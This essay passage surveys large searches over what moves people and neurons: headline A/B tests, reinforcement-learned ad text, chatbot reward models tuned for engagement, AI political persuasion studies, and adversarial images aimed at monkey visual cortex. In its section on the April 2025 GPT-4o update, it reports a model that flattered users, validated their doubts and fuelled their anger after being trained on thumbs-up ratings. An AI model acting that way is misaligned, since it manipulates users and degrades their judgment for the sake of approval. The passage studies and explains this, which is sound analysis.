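In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of something to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. The company already has the users, so cost hardly limits the search. Consent rarely limits it either, since users seldom know when a particular test is running.

The publisher Upworthy chose its headlines by testing which attracted more clicks. *When curiosity gaps backfire* describes an archive of more than 27,000 of these tests from 2013 to 2015, when the site reached about 50 million people a month. Each test usually compared four or five combinations of headline and picture. That makes over 100,000 candidates, about as many as ten full-length runs of the image search by Reznik and colleagues, but Upworthy compared only a handful for each story.

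Meta searched more deeply. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a reward model on past ads that differed only in their text. The reward model, in effect a surrogate for the audience, predicted which text would get more clicks. Meta then trained a language model to write text that the reward model scored highly. For ten weeks in 2024, 34,849 advertisers received suggestions either from this model or from one that only imitated selected ads. The advertisers created 640,000 ad variations in total.

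The new model raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% of views to 3.3%. That is an effect of about h = 0.01 on the scale used earlier for comparing proportions. The published standard error is consistent with a rise of between 0.7% and 13%. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more variations. Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that do best, so some of the gain may have come from the system having more variations to choose from.

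Such a small effect would be hard to detect in a paid experiment. Distinguishing 3.3% from 3.1% takes about 121,000 answers for each version, which would cost about $2,900 per version at 2.4 cents an answer.

Larger effects came from Chai Research, whose app lets millions of people a day talk to chatbots that play friends or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) had a chatbot write four candidate replies at a time and used a reward model trained on earlier users' behaviour to pick the one to send. They compared three such reward models with no reward model, giving each version its own group of new users for 30 days.

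| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users still active on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back. Both columns measure what companies call engagement, but they rank the versions differently, so even a very large search finds only the versions that score well on the measure its designers chose.

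### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update because of the users' response.

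OpenAI's explanation of the cause is more tentative than its account of what it did and saw. The company believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings probably made the flattery worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI published no effect sizes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. In an earlier statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI blamed a focus on "short-term feedback".

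Journalists and commentators have gone further. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and four said that users in the A/B tests were more likely to return to this version daily. They also write that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked, a firmer explanation than the company published. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them. A forum essay, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, argues that such tests probably favour keeping users over helping them, mainly because retention is easier to measure and more closely tied to revenue. This is plausible but inferred from companies' incentives.

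If OpenAI's explanation is right, the search found a human weakness that nobody had set out to find. The weakness had limits, since many of ChatGPT's most vocal users complained as soon as the update came out. People may give one such answer a thumbs-up in the moment but be put off when they see many like it.

### Paying 76,977 people to argue with a chatbot

Very large studies can also keep consent and ethics review and loosen only the limit on cost. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific. Participants gave informed consent, and bodies at Oxford, MIT and the UK AI Security Institute approved the research. In more than 91,000 conversations, 19 language models tried to move people towards a given position on one of 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes.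 At Prolific's recommended $12 an hour, paying participants for the conversation time alone would cost about $164,000.

Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The difference averaged 9.4 points across conditions, and the researchers then compared ways to increase it.

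| Change to the AI | Extra shift, in points |
| --- | --- |
| A newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| A reward model that picks the best of 12 or more replies, on open models | 2.3 |
| The same method on companies' own models, with up to 20 replies | 0.6 |
| A prompt to give facts and evidence instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |
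| Training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Optimisation therefore increased the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the best combination of these features would produce a shift of 15.9 points, 69% more than the average condition, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. They based this estimate on a statistical analysis of the same experiments and did not test the combination in a new trial. About 40% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later, so people weren't only agreeing with the chatbot to be polite.

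The last row resembles the result from the Zurich forum experiment, where the model trained on past successes did worst. Copying what worked before seems less useful than generating several options and choosing among them.

A later project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), varied the persuader even more widely, comparing AI with people in 18,978 conversations. The researchers searched directly for some of the human persuaders through a four-round tournament, in which 1,154 laypeople held 9,475 conversations and the best performers advanced. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and later coached 43 of them for about eight hours with the AI that had beaten them.

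| Persuader | Shift compared with a neutral chat, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

Testing only human persuaders, even these very good ones, would have put the largest shift at under 10 points. The AI did better mainly by supplying more information. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters', it only tied with the coached group. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

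### What monkeys add

The limits on time and on what researchers may do are looser in experiments on monkeys. A monkey can't consent, so a different kind of committee decides whether an experiment can go ahead. In the United States, this committee considers the animals' pain and distress and whether the researchers could use an alternative. Such committees allow researchers to implant electrodes in a healthy monkey's brain for a vision experiment, which an ethics board would almost certainly not allow with a healthy human volunteer.

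The electrodes also make each trial far more informative. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up. A monkey looks at a dot while pictures appear five times a second, and gets water for keeping its gaze steady. Each presentation gives a graded reading from about ten places in the brain, whereas a person would press one button. The trials are also faster. At five pictures a second, 20,000 presentations take under two hours if the monkey never looks away, while a person answering every seven seconds would need 39 hours.

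The team recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that helps to recognise objects. On the first day of each experiment, they used 20,000 to 22,000 presentations to fit a model that predicted how a monkey's recording sites would respond to any picture. Overnight, they used the model's gradients to design perturbations that would push those sites towards a chosen pattern of activity, and they tested these perturbations the next day.

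Across four of the experiments, in three monkeys, the perturbations typically moved activity 2.7 standard deviations in the chosen direction. A site's normal range spans about four standard deviations. Unwanted changes in other directions were less than half as large. In one demonstration, the researchers made the average responses spell out the MIT logo. The perturbations were nearly invisible to the naked eye, but nobody tested whether they changed what the monkeys, or people, thought they saw. The model predicted larger effects than the monkeys showed, much as surrogates for human vision and choice do.

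Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) connected monkeys' brains with people's answers in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*. They altered human faces to look like monkey faces, monkey faces to look human, and random noise to look like a human face. One group of methods used a model fitted to only 22 neurons from one monkey. The researchers showed the pictures to two monkeys and to online participants, who had at least a second to look and up to four seconds to answer.

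| Change attempted | Success with people | Success with monkey neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human face to monkey face | 64% | 21% |
| Monkey face to human face | 77% | 69% |
| Noise to human face | 94% | 91% |

These are the best results for the largest changes tested, which averaged about 28 brightness levels out of 255. The middle figure for neurons means little, because ordinary blurring and noise also produced high success rates there. With people, untargeted changes never succeeded more than 31% of the time.

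The first row is the most interesting for a search. The method that worked best on people used the model of monkey neurons, and it clearly beat blending in a monkey face. Pictures designed to fool ordinary networks hardly worked, as in the later human experiments that compared surrogates. In the last row, by contrast, the most successful method blended a real face into the noise, so people who reported a face were arguably right.

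Yuan and colleagues found that it took over 100 times as much change for half the altered faces to fool people as it did to fool networks, measured by squared differences. Measured by average change per pixel value, the gap is between 11 and 19 times. They say the gap is probably an overestimate, because they could optimise images for the networks much more easily than for people.

### How effects grow with more searching

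The clearest measurement comes from a third monkey experiment, in Guo, Lee and colleagues' *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022). Each day, they designed perturbations with a model of 21 recording sites, showed them to a monkey for about five hours, and refitted the model to the responses. Between the second day and the sixth, the model's data grew from 20,000 samples to 100,000, and the effect of the smallest perturbations on the neurons grew 2.7 times.

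Those perturbations had an L2 norm of 1, a smaller change than turning a single pixel from black to white. Random noise of the same size changed the neurons' responses much less. Guo and colleagues think this is why neuroscientists had systematically underestimated how sensitive these neurons are. By the end of the search, the neurons' measured sensitivity was slightly higher than that of units in adversarially trained networks, but about ten times lower than that of units in an ordinary network. This measurement is only a lower bound on the neurons' sensitivity.

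Growth was slower in the other settings. Irvine and colleagues trained reward models on between 62,000 and 24 million chatbot replies. Each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. The gain reached 50% with no sign of levelling off, though a change in the model's input accounted for 14 points of that. Compared with choosing from four candidate replies, choosing from eight lengthened conversations by about 7%, and choosing from 16 by about 14%. In both cases, each further gain of the same size required multiplying the amount of data or the number of candidates again.

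Simple statistics would produce a similar pattern. Suppose the effects of candidate replies follow a bell curve and a perfect judge picks the strongest. The best of 12 will be about 1.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so doubling the advantage takes about 83 times as many candidates. If the candidates are nearly alike, the advantage is small however many the search tries. Hackenburg and colleagues use this to explain why their reward model helped so little with companies' own models.

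The monkey search may have grown faster because it used gradients, rather than luck, to design each perturbation. Each day's failures also improved the next day's model. But two measurements are too few to show the shape of a curve, and a neuron's firing rate has an upper limit.

Some results suggest a ceiling. The debaters' improvement after coaching was small enough to be chance, so practice alone may not take human persuaders much further. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that put a hard psychological limit on how far anyone can be persuaded, but their experiments didn't reach one. For neurons, the obstacle may be the surrogate. When Gaziv and colleagues replaced the monkey with a simulated one, their method still achieved only a fifth of the precision the model predicted, even with as many training pictures as ImageNet, which has more than a million, so more data of the same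 kind might not close the gap.

### From clicks and neurons to mistakes

Engagement alone doesn't show whether someone was fooled, because there is no correct answer to compare it with. Someone who clicks on a better-written ad for a bookshop may simply want a book. A long conversation with a chatbot could mean that the chatbot has misled the user, or that the user is enjoying the conversation.

Changing someone's mind comes closer to fooling them, but the new opinion may be better than the old one. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, so some participants were probably misled. But the false claims don't seem to be why participants changed their minds, since instructing a model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive. A study of errors would have to ask participants afterwards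 which false claims they now believed.

Neural activity, by contrast, is closely linked to perception, but the recordings cover about ten or twenty sites in an area with roughly ten million neurons. Other neurons could correct for a few that respond wrongly, and many patterns of activity may lead to the same perception.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether people could see the smallest perturbations. Fifty online participants saw two pictures in quick succession and said whether they were identical. They were right 51% of the time, about the 50% expected from guessing. They scored 97.4% on catch trials, so inattention doesn't explain the result. These perturbations are therefore unlikely to dramatically change what people see. The result doesn't rule out a slight pull towards another category, because nobody asked participants what the pictures showed, and the perturbations were designed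 for one monkey's neurons.

The researchers offer two possible explanations for why vision seems so robust when its neurons are so sensitive. The brain may correct the errors at a later stage, or people's object recognition may be less robust than most people assume. They suggest testing the second possibility by running the same daily loop on people's answers. At 2.4 cents each, 100,000 answers would cost about $2,400 and provide about nine times as many trials as a full-length run of 11,000. The search would still be much weaker than the monkey experiment, because each trial would yield one button press instead of readings from 21 recording sites.
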